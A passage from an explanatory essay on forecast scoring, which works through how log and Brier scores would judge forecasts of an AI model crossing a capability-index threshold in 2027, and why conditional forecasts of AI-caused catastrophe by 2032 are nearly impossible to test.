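| No crossing: log score | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.2 to 1 for the 5% forecast |

If no model crosses, the 5% forecast scores better, but one quiet year is weak evidence. If the issuer repeated the warning every year, it would take more than eight quiet years to outweigh a single crossing, and 18 to reach 20 to 1 against the 20% forecast. A newspaper that reported "AI warning fails" in April 2028 would make the same mistake as the journalist who called a 25% forecast wrong.

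A crossing would be more informative, but it would not show that 20% was the right figure. A forecaster who had said 60% would have done better still, with a Brier score of 0.16.

### From the crossing to a catastrophe

A 30-point rise is not itself a disaster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two at the top of the index. One overall score can also hide differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A specialised model that was very good at designing pathogens might get a low overall score because it would do badly on most of the other tests.

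The issuer therefore has to state separately how the probability of catastrophe depends on the crossing. Suppose a catastrophe means an event caused by AI that kills at least a million people by the end of 2032, and the issuer gives it a 4% chance if a model crosses in 2027 and 1% if none does. With the issuer's 20% chance of a crossing, the overall probability is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.6%. Someone who accepts the 4% and 1% figures but gives the crossing only a 5% chance arrives at 1.15%. Once 2027 was over, both forecasters would give the same probability of catastrophe, 4% if a model had crossed and 1% if none had.

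| Claim | Issuer's figure | When it gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses in 2027 | 20% | April 2028 |
| Catastrophe by 2032, after a crossing | 4% | 2033, but only if a model crosses |
| Catastrophe by 2032, without a crossing | 1% | 2033, but only if none crosses |
| The crossing makes a catastrophe four times as likely | 4% against 1% | Never |

The last row is the reason for watching the index, but no outcome can test it, because if a model crosses, nobody learns what would have happened if it hadn't. Even for the forecast that does get a score, the score is nearly worthless. Suppose a critic thinks the crossing makes no difference and gives a catastrophe a 1% chance either way. If a model crosses and 2032 ends without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the critic by 0.99 ÷ 0.96, or 1.03 to 1. It would take 98 such crossings, all without a catastrophe, to reach 20 to 1.

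Forecasting a milder harm would give a faster test. The issuer might give a $10 billion cyberattack by AI agents a 15% chance after a crossing and 5% without one. A critic who says 5% in both cases would need 27 harmless crossings instead of 98, and a single attack after a crossing would favour the issuer by three to one. But the issuer would have to argue separately that whatever makes such an attack more likely also makes a catastrophe more likely, because the scores would not test that link.
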